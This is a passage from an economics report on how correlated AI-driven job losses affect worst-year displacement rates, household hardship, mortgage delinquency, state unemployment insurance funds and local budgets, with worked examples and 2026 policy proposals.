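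The average and the event correlation determine very little about the distribution beyond the 99th percentile. Frey and McNeil worked out the worst distribution consistent with both. For an average of 5% and an event correlation of 0.026, it has a 0.13% chance that everyone loses their job, and otherwise 4.9% of workers do. This is not a realistic forecast for AI, but it has the same average and event correlation as the distribution that gives 16.9% in the first table. A claim about the worst year in a thousand therefore depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution.

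### If the correlation is a guess

The correlation may be little better than a guess. Even for company defaults, which banks have studied for decades, estimates differ widely. For a large company with a 1% yearly risk of default, the Basel Committee's formula gives a latent correlation of about 0.19, while Frey and McNeil's estimates from Standard & Poor's records imply about 0.06. The 99th percentile of the yearly default rate is 7.3% with the first figure and 3.5% with the second, a difference of about a factor of two. Assuming independence avoids choosing between them, but it gives 1%, less than a third of the lower result.

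The best response is to show results for a range of correlations. The table gives the 99th percentile of the share displaced among 100,000 workers.

| Average risk | Independent | Latent correlation 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2.6% | 7.0% | 9.8% | 15.2% |
| 5% | 5.2% | 12.4% | 16.9% | 25.0% |
| 10% | 10.2% | 21.7% | 28.3% | 39.4% |

Suppose the average is 5% and the true latent correlation is 0.10. The forecast's 99th percentile will be 4.5 percentage points too low if the forecaster assumes half the true correlation, 8.1 points too high if they assume double, and 11.7 points too low if they assume zero.

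Zero is still a better guess than 0.05 if the true correlation is below about 0.017, and a better guess than 0.10 if it is below about 0.037. The national layoff example gave only 0.011, so for a forecast of the next 12 months, when employers' plans are already fairly clear, assuming a correlation of 0.10 could mislead more than assuming independence. The case for a higher figure is much stronger over several years, because the pace of AI adoption is harder to predict.

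Errors in the average job-loss rate matter at least as much as errors in the correlation. At a latent correlation of 0.10, doubling the average from 5% to 10% raises the 99th percentile from 16.9% to 28.3%, a larger increase than doubling the correlation produces. Digital Planet's scenarios differ by a factor of seven, so a forecaster with limited time should probably use most of it to estimate the average.

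## From joint job loss to household hardship

A simulation of job losses counts the couples in which both partners are displaced, but it doesn't show how many of them can still pay their bills. That depends on how long they look for work, what they earned, what they have saved and what they owe. Correlation affects hardship as well as the number of double losses, because people who lose a job when many others do usually take longer to find another and earn less in it.

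### Four thresholds

A forecaster can define hardship by several thresholds, and the stricter ones need more data.

| Threshold | A household crosses it when | Data needed besides the simulated job losses |
|---|---|---|
| No earner | Nobody in it has a job in a given month | How long each displaced worker takes to find work |
| Poverty | Its income for the year, including benefits, is below the poverty line for its size | Pay, benefits and household size |
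| Savings exhausted | Its spending has exceeded its income by more than it had saved | Savings, and the spending it cannot cut |
| Missed housing payment | It has no savings or credit left and cannot cover the rent or mortgage | Housing costs, and which bills people stop paying first |

To estimate household hardship, the forecaster draws a search length for each displaced worker in each run, making searches longer in runs with many job losses. Each month, the program adds wages and benefits, subtracts spending, and records when the household first crosses each threshold. A household's probability of hardship is the share of runs in which it crosses a threshold. The forecaster finds the 99th percentile by sorting the runs, as for job losses.

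The length of a job search matters because displacement is often brief. Mai studied 109,000 US workers whose employers made mass layoffs between 2007 and 2017. Their employment immediately fell by almost 20 percentage points relative to similar workers elsewhere, so most of them still had some earnings within the quarter.

Correlation between partners raises hardship only among couples who could cope with one job loss. The 2010 poverty line for a family of four was $22,050 (Landivar 2012, *Marital Homogamy and Economic Vulnerability During the Great Recession*). If two parents each earned $20,000, the family could fall below the line if one of them lost a job for the whole year. If each earned $60,000, it could fall below only if both did. Correlation makes single losses rarer and double losses more common, so it would reduce poverty among families like the first and increase it among families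 like the second. People who live alone have no earner after losing their own job, whatever happens to anyone else.

### Whether the other partner can earn more

When one partner loses a job, the other may start work or work longer hours, which economists call the added worker effect. Guner, Kulikova and Valladares-Esteban (2025), in *Does the added worker effect matter?*, measured it using US survey data on married couples aged 25 to 54. In an average month between 1976 and 2019, about 10% of wives outside the labour force entered it. The chance was 6 percentage points higher if the husband had just lost his job.

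Few women can respond in this way. About 720,000 married women enter the US labour force each month, and Guner and colleagues estimate that at most 3.5% of them, around 25,000, are added workers. They calculate that the effect raised married women's participation by 0.25 to 0.72 percentage points. The pool is also shrinking, because about 74% of married women aged 25 to 54 are now in the labour force, up from 35% in 1960. A couple in which both partners already work has little scope to add more work, and its main protection is that the second job survives.

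Mai's study covers partners who already had jobs as well as those who didn't. On average, their employment hardly changed after the layoff and their earnings fell slightly, but these changes differed widely between couples.

| Partner of the displaced worker | Employment five years later | Quarterly earnings five years later |
|---|---|---|
| Mothers aged 25–49 | Over 3 points higher | Over $400 higher |
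| Fathers aged 25–49 | Slightly higher | No clear change |
| Wives aged 25–49 without children | Over 2 points lower | Nearly $400 lower |
| Partners aged 50–55 | About 1 point lower | Over $400 lower |

Even the mothers' extra $400 a quarter is small next to the roughly $2,500 a quarter that displaced men lost on average.

Mai suggests that childless couples are freer to move for the husband's next job, and that the wife often gives up hers. When the couple worked in the same broad industry, these wives' employment fell by 2.6 points more, and they were more likely to move. If the layoff came in a recession, the employment of young childless partners of either sex fell by a further 2.1 points. A partner's work therefore offers the least protection to some of the couples whose job risks are most closely linked.

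European estimates are also small. According to Mai's review, after a husband's displacement, wives' employment in Austria rose by about 1% and their earnings by 2%, while wives' earnings in Denmark rose by 0.5–1.5%. Benefits are more generous in Austria than in the United States, so Austrian wives probably have less income to replace. For a typical two-earner couple, a forecaster can reasonably set the added worker effect to zero.

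In the Great Recession of 2007–09, many couples needed to fall back on a spouse's earnings at the same time. Landivar, at the US Census Bureau, compared married couples in 2006 and 2010 in which both partners had worked within the past five years. Among women whose husbands were jobless, the share with jobs rose from 69% to 75%. Part of that increase arose because many men with working wives lost their jobs in the recession, not because wives took jobs in response.

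Women with jobless husbands were less likely to be working if the couple was poorer. In the lowest income group, 55% of these women were working in 2010, compared with 78% in the highest. Landivar's income groups include an estimate of what jobless partners could have earned, so the lowest group isn't poor merely because its members were out of work. Among construction workers, the share in couples where neither partner had a job rose by 1.2 points, and the share in couples where both worked fell by 5 points. Landivar concludes that the families who most needed a second income were the least likely to have one, because people with weak job prospects tend to marry each other.

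The experience of professional couples in that recession is a poor guide to the effects of AI. Unemployment in management and professional occupations was only 4.7%, compared with 16.1% in construction and related work, so a professional's partner usually kept their job. But 62% of men in management and professional occupations had wives in the same broad group. If AI displaced many professionals at once, these couples could be in the same position as construction workers' families in 2010.

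### Why each lost job costs more in a bad year

Displaced workers often lose much more than the wages they miss while looking for work. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, Davis and von Wachter (2011) used US Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to estimate displaced men's lost earnings over the next 20 years, discounting later years at 5% a year. The men were aged 50 or under and had worked for at least three years for the same employer, which had at least 50 staff and had cut 30% or more of them over two years.

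Men lost an average of 1.4 years of their previous earnings if they were displaced when national unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. NBER's research summary, *Recessions and the Cost of Job Loss*, gives the average loss as $77,557 in 2000 prices. *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions* reports a loss of 11.0% of future earnings in expansions and 18.6% in recessions.

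The expected cost of displacement therefore does depend on correlation, even though the expected number of displaced workers does not. In the earlier example of a million workers, 30,000 lose their jobs in an ordinary year and 230,000 in the one year in ten when AI adoption surges. If a surge pushes unemployment above 8%, the expected loss is

0.9 × 30,000 × 1.4 + 0.1 × 230,000 × 2.8 = 102,200 years of earnings.

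A forecaster who assumed that job losses were independent would expect about 50,000 every year, with 1.4 years of earnings lost per job, or 70,000 years of earnings in total. The true figure is 46% higher, and nearly two-thirds of that total comes from the one year in ten with a surge in job losses.

These estimates cover long-serving men at larger firms. Davis and von Wachter note that many job losses, perhaps most, cause little financial harm, so applying the loss of 1.4 years' earnings to every displaced worker would overstate the total. The loss per worker also rises with the national unemployment rate, not directly with the number displaced. If other employers quickly hired the workers AI displaced, each would probably lose less. But a worker who has to leave a shrinking occupation could lose more than average. *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions* models people who change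 occupation separately from those who don't, because their earnings recover differently.

### A couple with six months' savings

Suppose two partners each take home $5,000 a month. They could get by on $7,000 a month, including a $2,500 mortgage payment, and have saved six months of that, or $42,000. Each would receive $2,000 a month in unemployment benefit for up to six months. (These amounts are invented.)

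Suppose a couple spends $7,000 a month and has $42,000 in savings. Each partner takes home $5,000 a month and would receive $2,000 a month in unemployment benefits for six months after losing a job. If one partner loses a job and doesn't find another, the other's wage and the benefits cover the couple's spending for six months. After that they are $2,000 short each month, and their savings run out 27 months after the job loss. If both lose their jobs on the same day and neither finds another, they are $3,000 short each month while the benefits last, which uses $18,000 of their savings. They are then $7,000 short each month, and their savings run out a little over nine months after the job losses.

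Their chance of still being out of work by then depends on the job market. Landivar reports that the median spell of unemployment was 8 weeks at the start of the Great Recession and 26 weeks in June 2010. If half of displaced workers find a job every 26 weeks, 4.4% are still looking after 27 months, so the same share of couples who lose one job exhaust their savings. About 25% of couples who lose both jobs do, including some in which one partner finds work too late to prevent it. If half of displaced workers find a job every 8 weeks, the shares are 0.004% for couples who lose one job and 0.2% for those who lose both.

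The table applies these shares to a million such couples in which each partner has a 5% risk of displacement. It uses the combined model's chances of a double loss, which are 0.44% for partners with different employers and occupations and 2.2% for partners with the same employer but different occupations.

| Partners' job losses | Couples who lose both jobs | Savings run out, 8-week median search | Savings run out, 26-week median search |
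|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2,500 | 9 | 4,800 |
| Correlated, different employers | 4,400 | 13 | 5,100 |
| Correlated, same employer | 22,000 | 49 | 8,100 |

For most couples, the correlation between the partners' job losses makes little difference. In the weak job market, it raises the number who run out of savings by about 6% among couples with different employers. Most of the couples who run out have lost only one job. Among couples who share an employer, the increase is 67%.

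The state of the job market matters far more. In the first row, hardship is several hundred times as common in a weak market as in a strong one. Hiring is slow because many people have lost their jobs at once, so a forecaster who treats workers as independent will miss it. If one year in ten has a weak job market, the first row averages about 500 couples a year, while a forecaster who assumed a strong market every year would expect 9.

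Savings also matter a great deal. If the couples had saved one month's spending instead of six, about 33,600 would run out of savings in the weak market when job losses are independent, and 35,800 when the partners share an employer. Sharing an employer adds only 6% because a single job loss is enough to exhaust the savings of many of these households.

The example leaves out two things that would worsen hardship. It assumes that workers return to their old pay when they find work, but Mai found that displaced workers still earned over $1,000 a quarter less than similar workers five years later. It also assumes that partners look for work independently, but two claims clerks in one town would be applying for the same vacancies. However, it overstates the strain on couples whose job losses are months apart, because it assumes that both partners lose their jobs on the same day.

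### Mortgages held by the safest borrowers

One stress test, which works borrower by borrower, found that AI adoption raised capital needs six times as much for the safest class of mortgage borrowers as for the riskiest. Hurlin and Pérignon, who ran the test, argue that AI can weaken borrowers' ability to repay by displacing them or holding down their pay. The mortgages are synthetic, so the test shows where losses would fall if exposure reduced incomes, but not how often that will happen.

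The way banks calculate capital probably explains part of the difference, so the result doesn't mean that safe borrowers become six times as likely to default. The table assumes that AI adds half a percentage point to every borrower's yearly risk of default, and it uses the Basel Committee's latent correlation of 0.15 for mortgages.

| | Very safe borrowers | Risky borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk of default | 0.1%, rising to 0.6% | 5%, rising to 5.5% |
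| Defaults in the worst year in a thousand | 2.0%, rising to 7.7% | 31.3%, rising to 33.2% |
| Increase in unexpected defaults, which capital has to cover | 5.2 points | 1.3 points |

The same change in risk therefore adds four times as much to the capital needed for the safe loans. Riskier borrowers would still default far more often, so the result matters more for banks, which hold little capital against loans they consider safe, than for forecasting how many families lose their homes.

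HEC Paris' *How AI creates blind spots in stress tests* summarises an article in which Hurlin and Pérignon call on banks to include occupational exposure to AI in their credit assessments. For a household forecast, both partners' occupations would be more useful, since many couples can keep paying the mortgage on one salary.

### The mortgage scenario that moved markets

In February 2026, Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* made the same concern famous. It is a fictional memo from June 2028, when unemployment is 10.2% and the US stock market has fallen 38% from its peak. Its preface describes it as a scenario, not a prediction. In the memo, companies replace office workers with AI, the workers spend less, and companies that have lost sales cut costs by buying more AI.

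The scenario then describes trouble in the $13 trillion US mortgage market. The borrowers affected have excellent credit scores and made 20% down payments, so their loans were sound when banks made them. One character loses a $180,000 job as a product manager and ends up earning $45,000 as an Uber driver. At first, such borrowers keep paying their mortgages by drawing on savings, pensions, credit cards and loans against their homes. By June 2028, house prices have fallen by 11% in San Francisco and 9% in Seattle, and late payments are rising in areas with many technology and finance workers. Mortgage delinquencies are still well below their 2008 level, and the memo's narrator fears a full crisis that has not yet happened.

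The essay appeared on a Sunday, and the stock market fell that week. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) attributes the fall partly to the essay. According to *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a finance newsletter, the Dow Jones index lost 821 points and IBM's shares fell nearly 13%. The size of the reaction shows how nervous investors were, but it isn't evidence that the scenario is likely.

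Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, describes a reply that Frank Flight wrote for Citadel Securities, a large trading firm. Flight pointed out that job advertisements for software engineers had risen 11% in a year. Flight expects AI to spread slowly at first and then level off, as earlier technologies did, and thinks that heavy demand for computing power would raise its price until some human workers were cheaper. Flight also argues that higher productivity lowers prices and raises profits, and that people and firms spend or invest the gains.

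This reply is more convincing about national income than about mortgages, because profits that shareholders spend can support jobs elsewhere without helping a displaced manager pay the mortgage. Lichtenberg also reports that the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky partly defended the scenario by citing the "Engels' pause", a period in early industrial Britain when output per person grew but wages stagnated. A similar period could leave households struggling without the collapse in spending that Citrini imagines.

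In a U.S. News article republished by WTOP, Greg Willett, an economist at a rental insurance company, says he expects people to miss credit card and car payments before mortgage payments, so housing would suffer only after a delay. Michael Merritt, who handles defaults at BOK Financial, says in the same article that lenders have more ways to help borrowers than they had in 2008. A simulation should therefore make households that exhaust their savings miss other payments before mortgage payments, and let some that miss mortgage payments keep their homes.

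### What delinquency data show now

US mortgage delinquencies are rising, but mainly among borrowers the scenario does not describe. McBride (2026), in *MBA*, quotes the Mortgage Bankers Association's figures for the third quarter of 2026. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures loans mostly for people with small deposits or weaker credit, while conventional loans have no government insurance.

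| Share of mortgages | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one payment late, all loans | 3.99% | 4.42% |
| At least one payment late, conventional loans | 2.62% | 2.73% |
| At least one payment late, FHA loans | 10.78% | 11.74% |
| At least 90 days late or in foreclosure, all loans | 1.61% | 2.12% |

*Where Are Mortgage Delinquencies Rising the Most?* (2026), from the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics, shows an equally clear difference between rich and poor areas. In the poorest quarter of zip codes, the share of mortgage debt that became at least 90 days late in a year rose from about 0.5% in 2021 to nearly 3% in late 2025. In the richest quarter, it stayed low. The national share was about 1.3% in 2025, compared with more than 8% around the Great Recession. It was 1.52% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the New York Fed's *Household Debt Balances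 Decreased Slightly; Credit Card Delinquency Transition Rates Remained Steady* (2026). Derby (2026), in *NY Fed finds troubled debt levels ticked up in third quarter*, reports that 5% of all household debt was late in the third quarter, about the same as before the pandemic.

Mortgage delinquency is linked to local unemployment, as the scenario assumes. Liberty Street Economics found that serious delinquency rose by nearly 0.6 points in the counties where unemployment had risen most, and by about 0.2 points where unemployment was stable or falling. Delinquency was less strongly linked to falling house prices. A forecaster can use the 0.4-point gap to check whether simulated mortgage defaults respond to local job losses by a plausible amount.

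Well-paid borrowers are not in financial trouble so far, but that doesn't refute the scenario, because unemployment was only 4.1% in October 2026 and the scenario's mortgage trouble starts in 2028, after people have spent their savings. One of the scenario's early signs, increased borrowing against homes, has already appeared, but possibly for unrelated reasons. Borrowing through home equity credit lines grew by $48 billion, or about 12%, in the year to June 2026, according to the New York Fed. It has been growing since 2022, and the share becoming seriously late has not risen.

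### Higher pay and larger savings

AI displacement would probably cause less hardship per lost job than factory closures did. Most highly exposed workers are in occupations that score well for savings and transferable skills, and their partners are more likely to have jobs. New mortgages also go mostly to borrowers with credit scores above 760 (McBride, 2026, *Q3 NY Fed Report*), so fewer households start with a loan they can barely afford than before the 2008 crisis.

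High pay protects a household only if it leaves money to spare after expenses. A couple earning $250,000 with a large mortgage and one month's expenses saved would run out of money sooner than a couple earning $80,000 with a year's expenses saved. Unemployment benefits also replace a smaller share of a high salary, since US states cap weekly payments. In the Citrini scenario, high earners make up for lost income for two or three quarters, close to the nine months in the worked example, but neither figure comes from data on displaced office workers.

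About six million clerical workers combine high exposure with little to fall back on. Many of them could not manage for long after a single job loss, so a forecast of their hardship depends mainly on each worker's own risk of losing a job and on how quickly employers are hiring. The correlation between partners' job losses matters more for better-off couples, who can usually manage after one loss but not always after two. A forecaster should therefore draw savings and housing costs separately for each occupation and income group. Using the national average for everyone would understate the clerical workers' risk of hardship and overstate that of software developers.

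## From joint job loss to public budgets

A household that has run out of savings often turns to public support, and by then it is already paying less tax. When many people lose their jobs in the same year, governments spend more just as their income falls. Correlation between job losses hardly changes what governments spend and lose in an average year, but it greatly raises the cost in the worst years. The strain is greatest on state governments, because they pay most unemployment benefits and cannot borrow as freely as the federal government.

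### How a lost job reaches a budget

Unemployment benefits are the first cost. Each US state pays them from its own fund, which it fills mainly by taxing employers on wages. States set the amounts, partly by past earnings, while the federal government sets broad rules and pays some of the running costs (Congressional Budget Office, 2026). In the year to July 2026, the U.S. Department of Labor recorded an average payment of $492 a week for 15.9 weeks, or about $7,800 per claim. The maximum weekly payment ranges from $235 in Mississippi to $1,152 in Washington state, according to *UI Benefits Have Not Kept Up with the Rise in Unemployment* (2026), by the workers' rights campaign group NELP, so in a state with a low maximum, a software developer's claim costs little more than a clerk's.

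Job losses can also add to spending on other public support. Among households with someone on unemployment benefits, the U.S. Census Bureau found that 22% also received food assistance, compared with 13% of all households, and 38% had public health insurance for people on low incomes.

Many of these programmes assess household income, so their expected cost does depend on how often partners lose their jobs together. Suppose a couple qualifies for $12,000 of such help only when both partners are out of work. For a million couples in which each partner has a 5% risk of losing their job, this help would cost $30 million if job losses were independent, and about $53 million with the combined model's correlation for partners at different employers. Unemployment benefits for the same couples would cost about $1 billion at $10,000 per claim, so ignoring the correlation would understate the total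 cost by only about 2%.

Governments also lose tax revenue. The table shows an invented worker who earned $70,000 a year and is out of work for six months. The worker loses $35,000 in pay, receives $10,000 in taxable benefits and spends $10,000 less, with half of that cut falling on goods subject to sales tax.

| Channel | Calculation | Cost | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment benefits | One claim | $10,000 | State benefit fund |
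| Payroll tax for Social Security and Medicare | 15.3% of $35,000 | $5,400 | Federal government |
| Federal income tax | 12% of $25,000 | $3,000 | Federal government |
| State income tax | 4% of $25,000 | $1,000 | State budget |
| Sales tax | 6% of $5,000 | $300 | State and local budgets |

The table leaves out property tax because local governments lose it later, once enough people have lost their jobs to push down house prices.

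### Why states feel it hardest

In this example, the federal government loses more tax than the state does, but it can borrow to cover the loss. Nearly every state must balance its operating budget, so a fall in tax receipts soon leads to higher taxes or spending cuts. The benefit fund is separate from that budget. States build it up in good years to pay benefits in bad ones, but no federal rule sets how much it must hold.

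A state whose unemployment fund runs out can borrow from the federal government. The Treasury's general fund lends the money, with interest, to the federal account that lends to states (U.S. Department of Labor, *Advances to the Unemployment Trust Fund*). If a state still owes money on November 10 after two January 1sts have passed, the federal unemployment tax on its employers rises 0.3 percentage points above the normal 0.6%, and another 0.3 points each year after that (U.S. Department of Labor, *State Unemployment Insurance Trust Fund Solvency Report 2026*, 2026). Employers in California paid 1.8% for 2025, and the state also owed $628 million in interest for that fiscal year.

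The higher tax applies to every employer in the state, including those that laid nobody off. A federal loan therefore spreads the cost of a bad year over time, but doesn't share it with other states.

Repayment can take many years. One federal account still owes $2.5 billion to another from the 2007 recession. According to Axios' *Inside the unemployment mess that will hit Mass. business owners' wallets* (2025), Massachusetts projected that its unemployment fund could run out by late 2027, while employers would still be covering most of the state's pandemic-era federal debts into the 2030s.

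### What the funds hold, and whom they pay

The Department of Labor's recommended minimum standard for a state fund compares the fund's reserve with its costs in past bad years, both as a share of all wages paid in the state. Colorado's reserve is 0.55% of wages, and benefits in its three most expensive years of the past 20 averaged 1.36%. The ratio is 0.40, below the recommended minimum of 1.

On January 1, 2026, 18 of the 53 states and territories met that minimum, down from 31 at the start of 2020. Twelve had less than half the minimum. State funds together held $75.3 billion, and two states owed the federal government a total of $21.4 billion. California owed nearly all of that debt, and its fund held $20 million.

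Claims cluster strongly by year. The table uses figures from the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Outlook*.

| Fiscal year | New recipients as a share of covered workers | Regular state benefits |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3.5% | $26.9 billion |
| 2020 | 21.3% | $125.3 billion |
| 2021 | 6.4% | $61.3 billion |
| 2022 | 2.9% | $22.2 billion |
| 2023 | 3.4% | $29.2 billion |
| 2024 | 3.5% | $35.3 billion |
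| 2025 | 3.6% | $38.2 billion |

In five of the seven years, the share was between 2.9% and 3.6%, so a forecaster who had seen only those years would have thought it very stable. The pandemic was an unusual shock, and AI is unlikely to put a fifth of workers out of work within months. Still, current reserves would cover only about 60% of the regular benefits that states paid in 2020.

State unemployment insurance funds would face much larger claims if more unemployed people received benefits. Cramer and Nunn (2026) found in *Understanding Eligibility and Take-Up in State Unemployment Insurance Programs* that 23% of unemployed people in the median state received benefits in 2024. The share was 13% in the fifth-lowest state and 40% in the fifth-highest. In February 2026, 1.85 million people were on state benefits, equal to about 24% of the 7.57 million unemployed.

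Many unemployed people don't qualify for unemployment insurance because they quit, have just entered the labour force or have used up their benefits. Cramer and Nunn estimate that shorter time limits on benefits and more long-term unemployment have reduced eligibility since 2000. Some who qualify never apply, because they expect to find work soon or consider the process too difficult.

When few unemployed workers receive benefits, state unemployment funds look safer because households bear more of the loss. In Florida, the unemployment rate rose from 3.4% to 4.3% during 2025, but the number of people receiving benefits fell by 12.8%. Forecasters can't assume that claims will rise in proportion to job losses, and should estimate for each state the share of displaced workers who will claim benefits.

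### A state with $3 billion in reserve

Suppose a state has 5 million covered workers, each with a 5% chance of claiming benefits in a year. Suppose also that each claim costs $10,000 and the fund holds $3 billion. For comparison, about 3.6% of covered workers nationwide started receiving benefits in fiscal 2025, at an average cost of about $6,900 each.

The expected cost is 5 million × 5% × $10,000, or $2.5 billion. If workers' claims are independent, the standard deviation is only about 490 claims, or $5 million. The fund runs out if there are 50,000 more claims than expected, which is more than 100 standard deviations, so in practice it never runs out.

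With a latent correlation of 0.10, the one-factor formula gives a 99th percentile claim rate of 16.9%, or about 845,000 claims costing $8.4 billion. The fund runs out when more than 6% of workers claim, which happens in about 30% of years. In those years, the average shortfall is $1.6 billion.

The 30% figure depends heavily on leaving out the taxes the fund collects during the year. Nationally, these taxes exceeded regular benefits by about $7 billion in fiscal 2025. The table shows the results if the state also collects $2.5 billion in taxes during the year. The middle column uses a latent correlation of 0.017, the sum of the national and regional figures in the earlier example based on past layoffs.

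| Illustrative state fund | Independent | Latent correlation 0.017 | Latent correlation 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99th-percentile cost | $2.5 billion | $4.4 billion | $8.4 billion |
| Chance that claims exceed the $3 billion reserve | Practically zero | 21% | 30% |
| Chance that claims exceed the reserve plus $2.5 billion in taxes | Practically zero | 0.05% | 6% |

If the next few years resemble past ones, the fund is fairly safe, and treating job losses as independent does little harm. But if the pace of AI adoption is as uncertain as the published scenarios suggest, the fund runs out about once in 16 years.

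A larger reserve would remove most of that risk. With a latent correlation of 0.10, costs in the worst three years out of 20 average about $5.7 billion, so the federal minimum reserve would be roughly that amount. A fund with that reserve and $2.5 billion in taxes would run out in about 1% of years. The example state has about half of the minimum, similar to the weakest dozen funds.

The cost per claim also rises in bad years because claimants take longer to find work. Suppose benefits last up to 26 weeks. If half of the remaining claimants find work every 8 weeks, the average claimant draws benefits for about 10 weeks, compared with about 19 weeks if half find work every 26 weeks. A fixed $10,000 per claim therefore probably understates the cost of the worst years.

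The state's general budget would lose tax revenue in the same years. At $1,300 of lost income and sales tax per claimant, the loss would be about $325 million in an average year and $1.1 billion at the 99th percentile. The federal loan to the benefit fund doesn't cover this loss.

### Sharing the risk between states

States could pool their risks by paying into one federal fund that covers everyone's claims. Suppose that 0.06 of the 0.10 latent correlation comes from national influences and 0.04 from influences that affect only one state. In a pool of many states, the state influences largely cancel out, leaving only the 0.06. The 99th percentile of the claim rate then falls from 16.9% to 13.4%, and the corresponding cost per 5 million workers falls from $8.4 billion to $6.7 billion.

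The benefit depends on how much of the correlation is local. The table assumes that the pool holds $3 billion for every 5 million workers. Like the first calculation, it leaves out taxes collected during the year.

| National part | Local part | 99th-percentile claim rate in the pool | Cost per 5 million workers | Chance that the pool runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 16.9% | $8.4 billion | 30% |
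| 0.08 | 0.02 | 15.2% | $7.6 billion | 29% |
| 0.06 | 0.04 | 13.4% | $6.7 billion | 29% |
| 0.02 | 0.08 | 9.2% | $4.6 billion | 23% |

Pooling makes shortfalls smaller but hardly less frequent, because this reserve is only 20% above the expected cost and a mildly bad national year is enough to exhaust it. The second row uses the combined model's estimate, which puts 0.08 of the correlation at national level and 0.02 at regional level. With that split, pooling reduces the 99th-percentile cost by only about 10%.

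A pool shared among states would have helped far more in the China shock, when losses were concentrated in a few places. For AI, it would help a state whose main insurers or state offices all automated in the same year, but it would not protect states against a rapid national surge in adoption. Only borrowing or larger reserves can cover a national shock. In fiscal 2020, the federal government spent $275 billion on one temporary supplement to unemployment benefits, more than twice what the states paid in regular benefits.

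Pooling also has a drawback that the table leaves out. States with large reserves would subsidise those that had saved little, giving every state less reason to save, unless contributions reflected each state's risk.

### Local services after the China shock

Cities, counties and school districts can also run short of money when many residents lose their jobs. Feler and Senses (2017), in *Trade Shocks and the Provision of Local Public Goods*, studied this in places that competed with Chinese imports. They compared changes in local budgets between 1990 and 2007, using the same 722 commuting zones and measure of import exposure as Autor and colleagues.

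On average, local governments raised about 61% of their revenue themselves, and the rest came mostly from the state. Property tax made up around 80% of their tax revenue. The table shows Feler and Senses' estimates of the effect of an extra $1,000 of imports per worker over a decade, compared with less exposed zones.

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Median house value | −5.4% |
| Revenue per resident that local governments raise themselves | −2.9% |
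| Total local revenue per resident, including transfers | −1.9% |
| Total local spending per resident | About −1% |
| Spending on public welfare | −7.7% |
| Spending on public housing | −6.8% |
| Spending on public transport | −2.4% |
| Spending on education | −0.9% |
| Spending on public safety | No clear change |
| Property crime | +3.5% |

The furniture town in the earlier example had about $2,470 more imports per worker than the food town, so its own revenue per resident would have fallen by about 7% relative to the food town's. Its services would have shrunk while more of its residents were poor. Feler and Senses also found more students per teacher in exposed zones, and other research found that fewer teenagers there were dropping out of high school.

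Transfers from state and federal governments could have made up some of the lost revenue, but on average they didn't change in exposed zones. They fell when the rest of the state was also losing out to imports. This was common, because the correlation between a zone's exposure and that of the rest of its state was 0.42. A state can use taxes from other towns to help one that is struggling, but not if they are all struggling at once.

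AI could make this problem worse, because exposure to AI is spread more evenly across towns. If most towns in a state lose office jobs in the same years, the state will have less money to give them when they need it most.

Wang, Spreen and Yang (2022), in *A Replication of "Trade Shocks and the Provision of Local Public Goods"*, found these results generally robust to changes in the sample and method. They also found that much of the fall in spending came from local governments buying fewer fixed assets, and that the governments' cash and investments shrank. A town can postpone replacing a school roof for years, so a forecast that covers only the first year or two would miss some of the damage.

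Feler and Senses treated zones as separate observations in their main estimates, and the placebo test by Adão and colleagues suggests that this makes such results look more certain than they are. The estimates are also relative to other zones. House values rose during the period even in the most exposed quarter of zones, but by less than elsewhere. Property tax may also respond slowly, because governments reassess values with a delay and often raise the tax rate when prices fall.

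### Proposals and official projections

The US government's projections for unemployment benefits leave out this risk. The Department of Labor's *Outlook* assumes that unemployment averages 3.7% in every year from 2027 to 2031, and it has no recession or AI scenario. Under that assumption, states' reserves net of loans grow from $56.9 billion at the end of fiscal 2025 to $132.4 billion at the end of fiscal 2031.

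A single path is a reasonable central forecast, but costs in the tail would be much higher. If an average of 3.6% of covered workers claim each year, as now, and the national latent correlation is 0.06, the 99th percentile would be about 10% of workers, or 16 million claims. At $7,800 each, those claims would cost $125 billion, about three times the $39.7 billion that the Department projects for 2027.

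Several proposals from 2026 would make unemployment benefits more generous. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) describes a bill that Democratic senators led by Ron Wyden introduced in October. The bill would set minimum federal standards, cover more kinds of workers and extend benefits to as long as 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5%.

The extension would cost nothing in ordinary years and a lot in the worst ones. If half of those still unemployed find work every 26 weeks, raising the limit from 26 to 52 weeks raises the average time on benefits from about 19 weeks to 28. At $492 a week, that would add about $3.9 billion to the example state's costs at the 99th percentile. If the state's fund had to pay, any shortfall would be much larger. If the federal government paid, it would protect the state against national shocks, which a pool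 of state funds cannot do.

*A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, published in October 2026 by the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, also recommends larger and longer-lasting benefits, with more uniform rules on who qualifies. It raises concerns about a separate programme for people who lose their jobs to AI, partly because eligibility would be hard to define and Congress would have to keep renewing it. Both concerns have a precedent in the federal programme for workers displaced by trade, which lost its authorisation in June 2022. Officials in that programme at least had import figures to help them judge eligibility, whereas for AI the only evidence would often be the employer's own explanation.

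Equitable Growth, a Washington research organisation, argues in *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* that uncertainty about AI's effects does not justify delay. Monroe (2026), also of Equitable Growth, argues in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* that sweeping job losses would require other responses in addition to unemployment insurance. Hertel-Fernandez (2026) proposes in *Solidarity Insurance for AI* that labour unions run both jobless benefits and retraining.

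Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) groups possible policies into "brakes, steers, buffers, and shifts", and the benefit proposals here are mostly buffers. Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, also from Brookings, proposes a new kind of insurance for displaced workers and estimates its cost. Whether such a plan is affordable depends on the years its cost estimates cover. A scheme that looks cheap at the average rate of displacement could cost several times as much in a surge.

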